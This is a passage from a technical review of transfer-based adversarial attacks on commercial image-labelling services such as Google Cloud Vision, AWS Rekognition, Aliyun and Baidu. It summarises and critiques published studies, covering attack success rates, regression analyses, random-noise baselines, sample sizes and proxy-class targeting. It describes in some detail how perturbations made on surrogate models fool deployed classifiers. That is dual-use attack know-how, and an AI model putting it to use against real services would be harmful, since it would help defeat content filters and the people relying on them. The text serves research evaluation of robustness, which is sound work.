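| AWS Rekognition | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Aliyun | 6.4 | 9.7 |

An attacker who chose a surrogate and an attack at random could expect to fool Google with almost one image in four and Aliyun with one in sixteen. Aliyun had the lowest misclassification rate but almost the highest matching rate, so the order of the services depends on the attacker's goal. Aliyun's matching rate is 3.3 points higher than its misclassification rate, so at least 3.3% of the images must have received both a correct label and the surrogate's wrong one. An attack that adds a false label without removing the true one would fail against a photo-search tool that looks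 for "baseball" anywhere in the list, but would succeed against a filter that blocks images with the added label.

Mao and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks can succeed against real services, contrary to the near-zero rates that Liu and colleagues had found with single surrogates. But the target in Mao's tests was whichever of nine other classes the surrogate happened to predict, often after an untargeted attack, rather than a distant label chosen by hand. The matching rates are also compared with zero, although some photographs may well have received a label that fits a second class before the attack, given mappings as broad as the one for "engine".

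To find the sources of variation, Mao and colleagues fitted a linear regression to 648 misclassification rates, one for each combination of a service, a ResNet surrogate and an attack. In its main form, the regression treats a rate as a sum:

$$\text{rate} \approx \beta_{\text{platform}} + \beta_{\text{surrogate training}} + \beta_{\text{attack}}$$

For a surrogate trained from scratch on unmodified images, the platform term is 23.5 points for Google and 7.4 for AWS. Using FGSM adds 7.3 points to each term, which gives estimates of 30.8% for Google and 14.7% for AWS. Using CW2 instead subtracts 4.7 points from each term, which gives 18.8% for Google and 2.7% for AWS.

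The platform alone explains 64.5% of the variance in the rates. Adding the surrogate's training raises this to just 65.6%, and adding the attack as well raises it to 89.9%. The surrogate's depth contributes nothing further. The differences among the 18 ResNets trained as surrogates therefore mattered very little compared with the choice of platform, which the attacker usually can't influence.

The simple sum gives each attack the same advantage on every service, yet it leaves only about 10% of the variance unexplained. It would have fitted much worse if the ranking of attacks had differed greatly between the four services. A test on one service would therefore have been a reasonable guide to the best of these nine attacks on another. The fit does not show whether a test on public models would have been as good a guide.

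"Platform" includes the service's model and training data, its vocabulary, the hand-made mapping, the threshold and any errors on unaltered images. So the 0.645 does not measure how much the models differ in robustness, and Mao and colleagues discourage readers from ranking the companies by these results. In the face task, which needs no label mapping, the platform explained less of the variance: 0.150 in how often a service took women for men and 0.352 in how often it took men for women. For women, the attack was the most important factor and explained another 0.340.

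Liu Yan's *Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* also found large differences between commercial services. An attack called Spatial Transformation succeeded on almost all images at Google, Microsoft and Clarifai but on only about half at Amazon. The attack used two queries per image, so its rates aren't comparable with those of Mao and colleagues. But Amazon was again harder to fool than Google, even with a different attack scored by a different team.

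### Laboratory findings tried on the services

Mao and colleagues compared their results with general conclusions from earlier laboratory studies, and several of those conclusions did not hold. They didn't measure a laboratory transfer rate for each of their settings.

Single-step attacks transferred better to the cloud services than their iterated versions, as laboratory studies had already found for FGSM. FGSM's misclassification rate was 7 points higher than PGD's, and Step-LLC's was 7.6 points higher than LLC's. The optimised attacks did worst, although they fool the surrogate most reliably. CW2 succeeded on every image against the surrogates, but FGSM beat it by 12 points on the services. CW2 also did worse than FGSM on the matching rate, which measures what CW2 was designed to achieve.

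Mao and colleagues suggest that an attack transfers badly when it uses too much information about the surrogate, and that the gradient at the original image is probably what transfers. This agrees with the usual explanation by overfitting. But the attacks also altered the images by different amounts. CW2 searches for a small change, while FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full budget, so part of FGSM's lead may come from damaging the image more.

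The advantage of a single step is also limited to a particular generation of attacks, since the ten-step MI-FGSM beat the single-step FGSM on every undefended public target in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

Some attacks have a confidence setting, κ, that lets the attacker require a larger gap between the surrogate's raw score for the wrong class and its score for the runner-up. Raising κ helped in earlier laboratory work, but κ was a poor predictor of success on the cloud services. In one test on AWS, raising it from 60 to 200 brought no improvement. Mao and colleagues point out that multiplying a network's parameters by a constant can enlarge its raw scores without changing any decision. When they measured the gap between probabilities instead, adversarial examples with larger gaps succeeded more often.

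A laboratory comparison of 18 classifiers found that adversarial examples made with VGG networks fool many kinds of model, while those made with other architectures rarely fool models outside their own family. On the four cloud platforms, no family did clearly better than the others. An attacker who relied on the laboratory result would have rejected ResNet and Inception surrogates that worked about as well as VGG.

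The results for **depth** are less clear. Earlier work had recommended simple surrogates. For the face task, ResNet-18 beat ResNet-50 by about two points, but for objects the three depths were practically equal. In a separate test, VGG-16 beat the 11-, 13- and 19-layer VGG networks by 7.8 points, and Mao and colleagues conclude that a middle depth is best. However, the other three networks differed from one another by less than 0.1 points, so the advantage appears only at 16 layers and could be a peculiarity of that one trained network. These results also don't refute the earlier recommendation, which defined simplicity by the smoothness of the surrogate's loss rather than the number of layers.

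Surrogates pretrained on all of ImageNet were about five points more accurate than the others. They raised the matching rate by 2.0 points but lowered the misclassification rate by 1.8. If pretraining makes a surrogate more similar to the commercial model it targets, and similarity helps transfer, both rates should have risen. Mao and colleagues take the mixed result as evidence that similarity between models is hard to define in a way that predicts transfer.

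Laboratory results support that caution. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) modified a ResNet-50 surrogate in five ways and attacked a public DenseNet-121 with each version. The modification that moved the surrogate's outputs furthest from the target's also gave the highest transfer rate, 99.5%, compared with 79.6% for the unmodified surrogate. *TransferBench* did find an advantage for similar surrogates, but it defined similarity by architecture family.

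Adversarial training of the surrogate had an equally small effect, raising the misclassification rate by about one point. *RobustBlack* found a much larger change on public targets. Mao and colleagues used a simple early form of adversarial training on a small set of images, which may have left their surrogates much less robust than those in *RobustBlack*.

### Random signs as an attack

The most important experiment in the study takes up only a few sentences of the paper. Mao and colleagues had noticed that the misclassification rate followed the overall size of a perturbation much more closely than its largest change to any single pixel value. They measured overall size by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes:

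$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_d^2}$$

The L2 norm's correlation with the misclassification rate exceeded 0.8. The correlation for the largest single change was at most 0.41, and it practically disappeared after the researchers controlled for the L2 norm.

A perturbation budget limits how much any single value can change, but the L2 norm can still vary. Under a budget of 0.1, an attack that changes only one value by 0.1 has an L2 norm of 0.1. An attack that changes all 786,432 values in a 512 by 512 colour image by 0.1 has an L2 norm of about 89.

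To test whether the perturbations' overall size was causing the errors, Mao and colleagues made perturbations without using a gradient. They randomly added or subtracted 0.1 from each pixel value, drawing new random patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had made 1,000 attempts. Then they sent the resulting image to the services.

The table compares these random signs with the gradient attacks, in percent. The FGSM columns are estimates obtained by adding up the published regression coefficients, which assumes that FGSM has the same advantage on every service:

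| Service | Average of all nine attacks | FGSM on the ResNets (estimate) | Random signs | FGSM on VGG-16 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2 | 30 | 39.1 | 45 |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3 | 26 | 36.7 | 42 |
| Aliyun | 6.4 | 14 | 25.4 | 30 |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1 | 14 | 16.5 | 29 |

Random signs beat the average attack on every service, and on Aliyun they succeeded four times as often. They also beat the estimates for FGSM on the ResNet surrogates. FGSM did clearly better only with VGG-16, the best surrogate in the study, where it led by about 5 to 12 points. On Google, random signs could account for 39 of the 45 points reached by the best combination of surrogate and gradient, if both attacks succeeded on the same images.

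This comparison is unusually fair for FGSM because both FGSM and the random signs change nearly every pixel value by exactly the budget, so their changes are almost the same size under either measure. The only systematic difference is that FGSM takes the direction of each change from the surrogate's gradient. PGD and CW2 change the image less overall, so a fair test of those attacks would need weaker noise.

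Each random-sign pattern had to fool the surrogate first, and this selection could raise the success rate on the services in two ways. Among the patterns for one photograph, it may favour those that would disturb other models too. It may also favour photographs that are easy to misread, since a photograph that already fools the surrogate is likely to pass on the first attempt. Mao and colleagues don't give a rate for the first random pattern on every photograph, which would have separated the effect of noise from that of selection. The 39.1% on Google is therefore an upper estimate of the rate for unselected noise, though probably not an extreme overestimate.

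Two other experiments suggest that noise alone can cause many errors. The random signs change pixel values by a root mean square of 25.5 on the scale from 0 to 255. In laboratory tests by Liu and colleagues, slightly weaker noise, without any selection, had made two public networks err about as often.

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, attacked Google's service with noise, without using a surrogate. They replaced randomly chosen pixel values with 0 or 255, starting with 5% of the values and adding 5% at a time until none of the returned labels was related to the original ones. The service labelled a teapot "biology" and an aeroplane "bird". Over 100 ImageNet photographs, they needed to replace 14.25% of the values on average, and 35% was always enough. This is much coarser than an attack within a budget, since replacing 14.25% of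 the values produces a root mean square change of at least 48, but people could still recognise the pictures. The test dates from April 2017, so the service may have differed from the version Mao and colleagues used.

Given these figures, if a study reports that 40% of its untargeted adversarial examples fooled a service, random signs of the same size might have fooled it on most of the same images. The 40% would then measure how well the service copes with damaged pictures rather than how well a pattern made for one model carries over to another. Only the difference between the attack's success rate and the noise's can be credited to the surrogate. Zhao and colleagues tried newer attacks on Google Cloud Vision but report no noise result for it.

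This objection is weaker for targeted attacks because noise seldom produces one particular label. Noise is more likely to do so with only ten classes and broad mappings, so a noise test would also have been useful for Mao and colleagues' matching rates.

A sound test would send each original photograph, a copy with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation, and the adversarial example. In a study of this scale, one noisy copy of each of the 200 photographs would add only 200 images to the 36,000 already sent to a service.

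### Errors present before the attack

The misclassification rate is calculated over all the images sent, including photographs that the service misread even without an attack. Mao and colleagues plotted clean accuracy at different thresholds and describe the four services as similarly accurate, but they didn't subtract the clean errors from the attack results.

DeepFool's results hint at how large these errors could be, because the attack changes images as little as it can. The regression coefficients imply average rates for DeepFool of about 18% on Google, 14% on Baidu, 2% on AWS and 1% on Aliyun. A nearly invisible change made for a small ResNet seems unlikely to cause errors on 18% of photographs on Google and hardly any on Aliyun. Some of Google's 18% may predate the attack, because the service misread the original photograph or scored its correct label below the 50% threshold. The services'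 similar clean accuracies suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The estimates may also be off, since the regression assumes that every attack has the same effect on all services.

If clean errors explain much of the difference, the platform's large share of the variance would partly reflect how well each service, mapping and threshold handled the 200 originals. Every setting uses the same photographs, so 20 originals that Google already failed on would add up to ten points to each of its rates, however many adversarial examples were tested. The standard errors of the platform averages are only 0.4 points, but they describe variation between settings and treat the 200 photographs as fixed. A rate of 23.2% on 200 independently chosen photographs would have a standard error of about 3 points.

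Mao and colleagues report that photographs the surrogate misread before the attack produced more successful adversarial examples, and they recommend using such photographs to test services. Clean errors may also explain part of this result. A photograph that confuses one model often confuses others, so the services may have misread many of these photographs even without the attack.

### Older attacks and a missing laboratory rate

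The newest of the nine attacks, PGD and RFGSM, appeared at a conference in 2018. None of the nine uses momentum, random transformations of the image or several surrogates at once, the techniques behind most later gains in the laboratory. The averages also give CW2, BLB and DeepFool the same weight as the other attacks, although an attacker who wanted transfer would have had little reason to use them in this form. The 23.2% for Google is therefore a poor estimate of what a skilled attacker could have achieved in 2022. Even the old attacks could do far better than the average, since FGSM on VGG-16 reached an estimated 45%.

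The study doesn't pair each of its 180 results with a transfer rate on a public target model. It therefore can't show whether a laboratory rate of 60% would have meant 60%, 30% or 10% on AWS, or whether an image that fooled a public model was more likely to fool a cloud service.

Mao and colleagues used a public model as a target in one test, which compared surrogates of different depths. Against a local VGG-16, their ResNet-34 examples transferred significantly better than those from ResNet-18 or ResNet-50. The three depths were indistinguishable on the four cloud services, so choosing ResNet-34 based on the local test would not have helped an attacker.

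## Whether stronger laboratory attacks do better against cloud services

Unlike Mao and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues report both a laboratory transfer rate and a service success rate for each attack. They made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50, counted how many fooled a range of public models, and sent a sample to Google Cloud Vision. An attack's transfer rate on a public model similar to the ResNet-50 was a poor predictor of its success on Google, but its rates on less similar models were much better predictors.

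### The same attacks on public models and on Google

The published version of the study, from September 2025, covers 23 transfer attacks and plain PGD. One attack appears twice with different surrogates, so there are 25 results. The test images are 5,000 ImageNet photographs that four public convolutional networks all classify correctly, and the perturbation budget is 16/255.

Zhao and colleagues sent Google's service only 100 adversarial examples per attack because of the cost. They counted a success whenever Google's top label differed from its top label for the unaltered photograph. This rule needs no label mapping, and it sets the clean error rate to zero by definition. It also favors the attacker, because a change from "dog" to "retriever" counts as a success even when both labels are right.

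These are some of the results, in percent:

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6 | 43.6 | 21.2 | 55 |
| AA | 61.8 | 43.5 | 26.1 | 67 |
| Admix | 86.7 | 53.4 | 26.5 | 67 |
| DI | 99.0 | 69.8 | 36.9 | 65 |
| RFA | 77.7 | 81.1 | 73.3 | 77 |
| TTP | 97.1 | 89.0 | 64.3 | 67 |
| GAP | 82.1 | 65.1 | 34.8 | 80 |
| CDA | 99.2 | 97.8 | 82.1 | 86 |
| GAPF | 99.6 | 99.2 | 72.5 | 94 |

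DI is the random-resizing attack that other studies call DIM. Its lead over PGD is 19 points on DenseNet-121 but only 10 on Google. It also beats GAP by 17 points on DenseNet-121, but loses to it by 15 on Google. DI and GAPF are nearly tied on DenseNet-121, but GAPF leads by 29 points on Google. AA, Admix and TTP each fooled Google on 67 of 100 images, although their rates on DenseNet-121 range from 61.8% to 97.1%.

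Google was easier to fool than ViT for all 25 attacks, by margins ranging from about 3 points for TTP to 45 for GAP. Part of the gap may come from scoring, because the ViT result counts only wrong labels, while the Google result also counts harmless changes. Zhao and colleagues warn that the Google column isn't directly comparable with the others. The absolute success rates are therefore of little use, but the order of the attacks can still be informative, because all 25 were scored by the same rule on Google.

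### Which public model predicts the result on Google

A correlation coefficient shows how closely the two sets of rates follow each other:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(g_i - \bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (g_i - \bar g)^2}}$$

Here aᵢ is the transfer rate of attack i on a given public model, gᵢ is its success rate on Google, and the bars mark averages over all the attacks. A value of 1 means the Google rate rises in a perfectly straight line with the laboratory rate, and a value near 0 means the two rates have almost no linear relationship.

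The coefficients below are new calculations from the published rates; Zhao and colleagues do not report them. The last column leaves out the five generative attacks (GAP, CDA, GAPF, BIA and TTP), which work differently from the rest and account for the four highest scores on Google.

| Public target | Average transfer rate | Correlation with Google, all 25 results | Without the generative attacks |
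|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 90.7% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| VGG-19 | 88.9% | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| PubDef | 77.1% | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Inception-v3 | 70.8% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| ViT | 43.2% | 0.70 | 0.71 |

PubDef is a model whose designers trained it specifically to resist adversarial examples made on public models.

The square of the coefficient gives the share of the variation in the Google rates that a straight line accounts for, which is about 49% for ViT and 7% for DenseNet-121. Both figures are uncertain because there are so few attacks. The usual 95% interval for the coefficient runs from 0.42 to 0.86 for ViT and from −0.14 to 0.60 for DenseNet-121. These intervals assume that the 25 results are independent, but many of the attacks are variants of one another, so the true uncertainty is larger.

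Success rates on the targets that were hardest to fool best predicted success rates on Google. This is partly because an attack that already fools a model on 99% of images has almost no room to improve, so success rates on that model can't distinguish a strong attack from a very strong one. Thirteen of the 25 results on DenseNet-121 are above 95%, but the same thirteen range from 27% to 82% on ViT and from 61% to 94% on Google.

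Saturation can't be the whole explanation. Among the twelve attacks that stayed below 95% on DenseNet-121, the correlation between the DenseNet-121 and Google rates is about −0.2. Zhao and colleagues also repeated the laboratory test at a budget of 8/255, where the DenseNet-121 rates ranged from 22.7% to 93.5%. They didn't test Google at that budget, but these less saturated rates can still be compared with the Google rates at 16/255. The correlation is −0.06 over all 25 results.

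The comparison between budgets is unfair to some attacks. When the budget halves from 16/255 to 8/255, CDA's success rate on DenseNet-121 falls from 99.2% to 45.4%, and RFA becomes weak because its surrogate was trained to resist changes of exactly that size. But without RFA's weaker version and the generative attacks, the correlation is 0.31 at 8/255 and 0.30 at 16/255, so removing the saturation made practically no difference. For the same 19 attacks at 16/255, the correlation for ViT is 0.63.

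A more likely reason is that DenseNet-121 resembles the surrogate. Both are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers, and both were trained on the same ImageNet photographs. A high rate on DenseNet-121 may mostly show that an attack suits networks of this type. RFA makes its adversarial examples on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. It does slightly worse than plain PGD on DenseNet-121, so a researcher who screened attacks on that model would have discarded it. But it has the second-highest rate on ViT and beats PGD by 22 points on Google.

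If a researcher can test on only one or two public targets, these results suggest choosing one with a different architecture from the surrogate, on which even good attacks fail fairly often. This evidence comes from only one surrogate and one service. A target can also be hard to fool for reasons that don't apply to the service. Almost every attack in the study succeeds between 22% and 26% of the time against the adversarially trained target, apart from RFA at 62%, so that target would barely distinguish the other attacks from one another.

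### Why the generative attacks did so well

Most of the attacks in the study adjust one photograph at a time. A generative attack instead trains a second network, the generator, on clean photographs until the patterns it produces fool a fixed classifier. The trained generator then turns any new photograph into an adversarial example in a single pass. GAP trains its generator to push the classifier's output away from the correct label, while GAPF trains it to disturb the classifier's middle-layer features, which different networks are more likely to share.

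GAPF (94%), BIA (88%), CDA (86%) and GAP (80%) had the highest success rates on Google. TTP, the only other generative attack, reached 67%. It trains its generators to make models output chosen labels, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted any change of label as a success in this test.

GAP, CDA, GAPF and BIA may lead for reasons other than the generator. Their settings list ResNet-152 as the fixed surrogate classifier, whereas the other attacks used ResNet-50. They also had more data and computing power, because their generators trained on many extra photographs.

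Generative attacks such as CDA also damage the images more than PGD does, although every attack has the same budget. Zhao and colleagues measured the overall change with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as an image differs more from the original. It averages 28.1 decibels for PGD and 24.2 for CDA. On the pixel scale from 0 to 255, these are root mean square changes of roughly 10 and 16, and the budget allows at most 16. Ten graduate students who compared 3,000 pairs of images also judged the generative attacks to be the most visible.

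This ratio involves no classifier, yet its correlation with the Google rate is −0.62 over the 25 results, nearly as strong as ViT's 0.70. So differences in how much the attacks change the pictures could explain much of the pattern on Google. Mao and colleagues had found the same connection on their four platforms.

Without the generative attacks, the correlation for size weakens to −0.35, while ViT's stays at 0.71. Attacks that change the image by the same amount can also differ in how often they succeed. MI and BIA have almost equal signal-to-noise ratios (24.9 and 24.6 decibels), but MI fooled Google on 61 images and BIA on 88. The pattern of the changes must therefore matter too, unless the photographs Google received for BIA happened to be much easier to attack.

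Generative attacks produce smoother, larger-scale patterns than the fine-grained ones from MI and its relatives. That smoothness is a weakness against NRP, a network that tries to remove adversarial patterns before classification. GAP, BIA and CDA succeed on less than 4% of images against NRP, while PI, a momentum attack, succeeds on 93.3%. This almost reverses their order on Google, where PI scored 59%. A service that cleaned its uploads with something like NRP would probably have resisted the generative attacks best, so it seems unlikely that Google cleaned uploads this way at the time of the test.

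### Accuracy lost on four other services

The laboratory ranking predicted the cloud results much better for a different set of attacks. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested nine attacks, including their own Gradient-Guided Sampling (GGS), on the image-labelling services of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei.

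GGS builds on MI, the momentum attack also called MI-FGSM. Before each of its ten steps, GGS computes the gradient at 20 points near the current image and averages them. It chooses each point from the gradient at the previous one:

$$\hat{x}_i = x_{t-1}^{adv} + |\tilde{p}| \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\tilde{g}_{i-1})$$

The image after the last completed step is x_{t−1}^{adv}, and g̃_{i−1} is the gradient at the previous sampling point. The random vector p̃ sets how far each pixel value moves to reach the new point, up to twice the perturbation budget, and the gradient's sign sets the direction. Purely random sampling tends to find regions where the loss is flat, which helps transfer. Following the last gradient directs the search towards regions where the loss is also high. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this change raised the average transfer rate on eight other public models from 63.7%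 to 79.9%.

Niu and colleagues report each service's accuracy on the adversarial examples. These figures are hard to compare directly because accuracy on the clean images varied widely: 81.3% at Alibaba, 47.0% at Tencent, 48.5% at Baidu and 64.3% at Huawei. After the MI attack, accuracy was 44.8% at Alibaba and 24.7% at Tencent, but this gap exaggerates Tencent's vulnerability because Tencent had already misclassified 53% of the images before the attack.

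Dividing the loss by the starting accuracy makes the services easier to compare:

$$\text{share of accuracy lost} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}$$

For MI, this gives (81.3 − 44.8) / 81.3 = 44.9% at Alibaba and (47.0 − 24.7) / 47.0 = 47.4% at Tencent, so the attack did about equally well on both. The table shows the result for every attack, in percent. The laboratory rate is the average over the eight public models other than the ResNet-50 surrogate.

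| Attack | Laboratory rate | Alibaba | Tencent | Baidu | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 28.6 | 44.9 | 47.4 | 38.8 | 61.1 |
| NI | 31.1 | 50.4 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 22.6 |
| GI | 36.0 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 41.0 | 24.0 |
| RAP | 46.1 | 72.2 | 56.2 | 61.2 | 26.6 |
| VMI | 48.1 | 56.5 | 51.5 | 51.3 | 26.9 |
| ANDA | 60.3 | 70.5 | 61.9 | 64.3 | 40.7 |
| GRA | 70.5 | 68.9 | 62.8 | 69.9 | 46.8 |
| PGN | 73.8 | 72.7 | 62.8 | 70.1 | 47.4 |
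| GGS | 79.9 | 80.7 | 70.4 | 77.5 | 66.3 |

GGS is the strongest attack on every service, as it is in the laboratory. The correlation between the laboratory transfer rate and the share of accuracy lost is 0.90 at Alibaba, 0.95 at Tencent and 0.96 at Baidu. The correlation is also at least 0.90 on each of these three services when the laboratory rate comes from DenseNet-121 alone, although that model was the worst predictor for Google in the other study.

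The difference probably comes from the attacks each study compared. Niu and colleagues tested nine methods that all adjust an image step by step using the surrogate's gradient, and the methods' transfer rates on DenseNet-121 ranged from 54.9% to 95.9%. Zhao and colleagues compared attacks of many different designs, and more than half had rates close to the maximum on that model. Laboratory rates may therefore be useful for ranking successive improvements to one kind of attack but much less useful for comparing different kinds.

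Attacks also differed less on the services than in the laboratory. At Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, a ten-point lead in the laboratory corresponded to only five to seven more points of lost accuracy. The weakest attacks did much better on these services than in the laboratory, while the strongest did about as well or slightly worse. This may be because any perturbation of this size makes the services somewhat less accurate, which would help every attack. Niu and colleagues didn't test random noise of the same size, so their results can't confirm this.

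MI is an outlier in Huawei's results. It is the oldest and weakest attack in the comparison, but it removed 61% of Huawei's accuracy, more than every other attack except GGS. It left Huawei with an accuracy of 25.0%, whereas the closely related NI attack left 49.8%. On the other three services, accuracy under the two attacks differed by less than five points. The correlation for Huawei is 0.51 with MI included and 0.95 without it.

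The published average for MI includes its 25.0% on Huawei, so the figure isn't an error in just one table cell. Zhao and colleagues found that MI changes images somewhat more than NI, but this gave MI no comparable advantage on the other three services. Huawei might have changed its service between the two tests, or MI's images might have been processed with different settings. Repeating the MI test on Huawei would have been an easy way to find out.

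The paper also doesn't state the surrogate, the number of photographs or the rule for matching a service's labels to ImageNet classes, all of which a reader would need to judge the service test. The comparison with ResNet-50 rates therefore assumes that the attacks would rank similarly on whichever surrogate Niu and colleagues used. A loose or strict label-matching rule could also explain some of the differences in clean accuracy. It affects the comparison between attacks less, since all nine presumably faced the same rule on each service.

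### How many images a service test needs

Small samples may explain some of the surprising rankings on Google. If an attack's true success rate is p and a researcher tests it on n randomly chosen images, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The measured rate falls within about two standard errors of the true one 95% of the time. For an attack that succeeds on 65% of images, the sizes are as follows:

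| Images tested | Standard error | 95% margin | Images that make up five points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.2 points | ±12 points | 3 |
| 100 | 4.8 points | ±9 points | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | ±3 points | 50 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | ±1.3 points | 250 |

Zhao and colleagues tested 5,000 images in the laboratory and 100 on Google, so the laboratory rates are about seven times as precise. The 29-point gap between GAPF and DI on Google is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 10-point gap between DI and PGD is only about one and a half times its standard error.

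One of the study's main findings is that DI, the earliest of the five attacks that transform the image while computing the gradient, beats all its successors in a fair comparison. On DenseNet-121, the order is DI, TI, VT, SI and Admix. On Google, the order and rates are Admix (67%), SI (66%), DI (65%), TI (62%) and VT (61%). Only six images separate first place from last on Google, so that test neither confirms nor contradicts the laboratory finding.

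Sampling error also limits the correlations. Without the generative attacks, the Google rates of the remaining 20 results have a standard deviation of 6.1 points. If each attack had its own random sample of 100 photographs, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, or nearly 60% of the variance. Even a perfect measure of each attack's true strength would then have a correlation of only about 0.64 with the Google rates, on average. ViT's correlation of 0.71 is higher, so it is probably partly due to chance, unless Zhao and colleagues used mostly the same photographs for every attack, which would cancel some of the error.

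Larger tests need not be expensive. A researcher needs about 2,300 images per attack to detect a true difference between 65% and 61% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing 25 attacks would take 57,500 images, which would cost between $17 and $86 at the prices that Shen and colleagues listed for other commercial services.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an even smaller test of a new attack, the Adversarial Flatness Attack (AFA). Like GGS, AFA looks for images in regions where the surrogate's loss is both high and flat. PGN, an earlier attack, looks for places where the gradient is small. Zhang and colleagues argue that the loss can still change sharply near such a place, so AFA also accounts for how much the loss itself varies around the image.

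One study tested Baidu's service, which recognises more than 100,000 categories, with adversarial examples made from 60 randomly chosen photographs, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate. An attack succeeded under the looser rule if Baidu's top label was wrong, and under the stricter rule if the correct label was missing from the top five. The stricter rule is better suited to a service that returns several reasonable labels, because moving the correct label from first to second place does not count as a success.

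AFA led every rival attack by at least five percentage points under both rules. Five points is three of the 60 photographs, so a lead of that size could be due to chance. In the case most favourable to AFA, it succeeded on every photograph where the best rival did, plus three more. Even then, if two equally good attacks differed on three photographs, one of them would succeed on all three a quarter of the time. If AFA and the rival instead differed on 15 photographs, with AFA succeeding on nine and the rival on six, two equally good attacks would produce a gap at least that large about 61% of the time. The lead under the second rule adds little evidence because it comes from the same 60 photographs.

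The laboratory evidence for AFA is much stronger. On six ordinary public convolutional networks, with 1,000 images and the same surrogate, AFA beat PGN, its best rival, by 4.3 to 6.1 points, which is at least about three standard errors on each network. The Baidu result is consistent with that lead, but a test on 60 photographs would often miss a lead of that size even if it carried over in full. Zhang and colleagues describe the Baidu confirmation as preliminary.

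## What the attacker knows about the target's training data and base model

In most laboratory tests of transfer, the surrogate and target models share ImageNet's classes and photographs. A commercial service may share neither, so the surrogate may lack the class the attacker wants the service to return. Or the operator may have built the service on a public network, in which case the attacker can download most of the target model.

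### No classes in common

In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues attacked models that shared neither classes nor training images with the surrogates. If the attacker wants the target to output "snake" but the surrogate has no snake class, the attack must instead raise the surrogate's score for a stand-in, called a proxy class.

To find proxies, the attacker sends the target ordinary photographs from each of the surrogate's classes and records the answers in a class correspondence matrix, which can be written as

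$$C_{ij} = \frac{\text{photographs of surrogate class } i \text{ that the target labels } j}{\text{photographs of surrogate class } i \text{ sent}}$$

If the target labels most lizard photographs "snake", the matrix entry for lizard and snake is large. An attacker who wants the target to answer "snake" then pushes a picture towards "lizard" on the surrogate. The attacker has to query the target to build the matrix, but only once, and needs just the top label for each photograph. The pattern of matches barely changed with the target's architecture. Most of the strong matches were intuitive, so an attacker might guess them without any queries.

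Inkawhich and colleagues compared two ways of pushing a picture towards the proxy. TMIM, a targeted form of the momentum attack, raises the surrogate's final score for the proxy class. The Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) works on the surrogate's intermediate layers instead. For each chosen layer ℓ, the attacker trains a small extra classifier that estimates, from the layer's output f_ℓ, the probability that the image belongs to the proxy class. The attack then looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

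$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\left[\,p\big(y_{proxy} \mid f_\ell(x+\delta)\big) + \eta\,\frac{\|f_\ell(x+\delta)-f_\ell(x)\|_2}{\|f_\ell(x)\|_2}\right]$$

The first term makes the picture's features at each layer in the set L resemble those of the proxy class. The second term, which has a small weight η, rewards moving the features away from those of the original picture.

The researchers grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broad ones, such as "bird" and "small vehicle", and split these between surrogates and targets, 15 each. In Test 1 the two halves contain related classes, with house cats on one side and big cats on the other. In Test 2 they have less in common, since all the dogs are on the surrogates' side and all the cats on the targets'. A third test used surrogates trained on ImageNet against public models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The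 perturbation budget was 16/255, and the targets classified every original correctly. These are some of the targeted success rates, in percent, averaged over six targets in the first two tests and three in the last:

| Test | Proxy class on the surrogate | Chosen class on the target | TMIM | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | Spaniel | Terrier or retriever | 13.8 | 69.2 |
| Test 1 | Small vehicle | Large vehicle | 6.2 | 65.3 |
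| Test 1 | Lizard | Snake | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Test 1 | Spider | Beetle | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Test 1 | Boat | Large vehicle | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Test 2 | Train | Large vehicle | 8.1 | 44.8 |
| Test 2 | Insect | Spider | 7.0 | 44.4 |
| Test 2 | Fruit | Fungus | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Places365 | Mountain tent | Campsite | 2.0 | 59.5 |
| Places365 | Geyser | Hot spring | 0.1 | 6.6 |

A targeted attack can work without a shared class, though not for every class. FDA's average success rate was 32.5% over the eleven pairs in Test 1 and 21.1% over the ten in Test 2. Both averages overstate how well the attack works in general, because the researchers chose the pairs with the strongest matches. Six of the 15 target classes in Test 1, including trains and computers, don't appear in any of the eleven pairs. Even a strong match didn't guarantee success, as boats and large vehicles show. Success also depended on the starting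 picture. The attack towards "snake" succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures.

The Places365 test also included eight classes that exist in both collections. FDA averaged 43.7% on these and 26.4% on the twelve without an exact counterpart. Having the right class on the surrogate helped but didn't ensure success. The attack produced "barn", a shared class, only 20.9% of the time.

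Inkawhich and colleagues compare their best results with about 50%, which they give as typical of the highest targeted rates between ordinary ImageNet models. Their best rates are no lower than this, even though the attacker's and target's models share no training data. But an attacker can hit one of 15 broad classes more easily than one of 1,000 narrow ones, so the comparison can't measure the effect of shared training data.

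### The cost of not sharing training images

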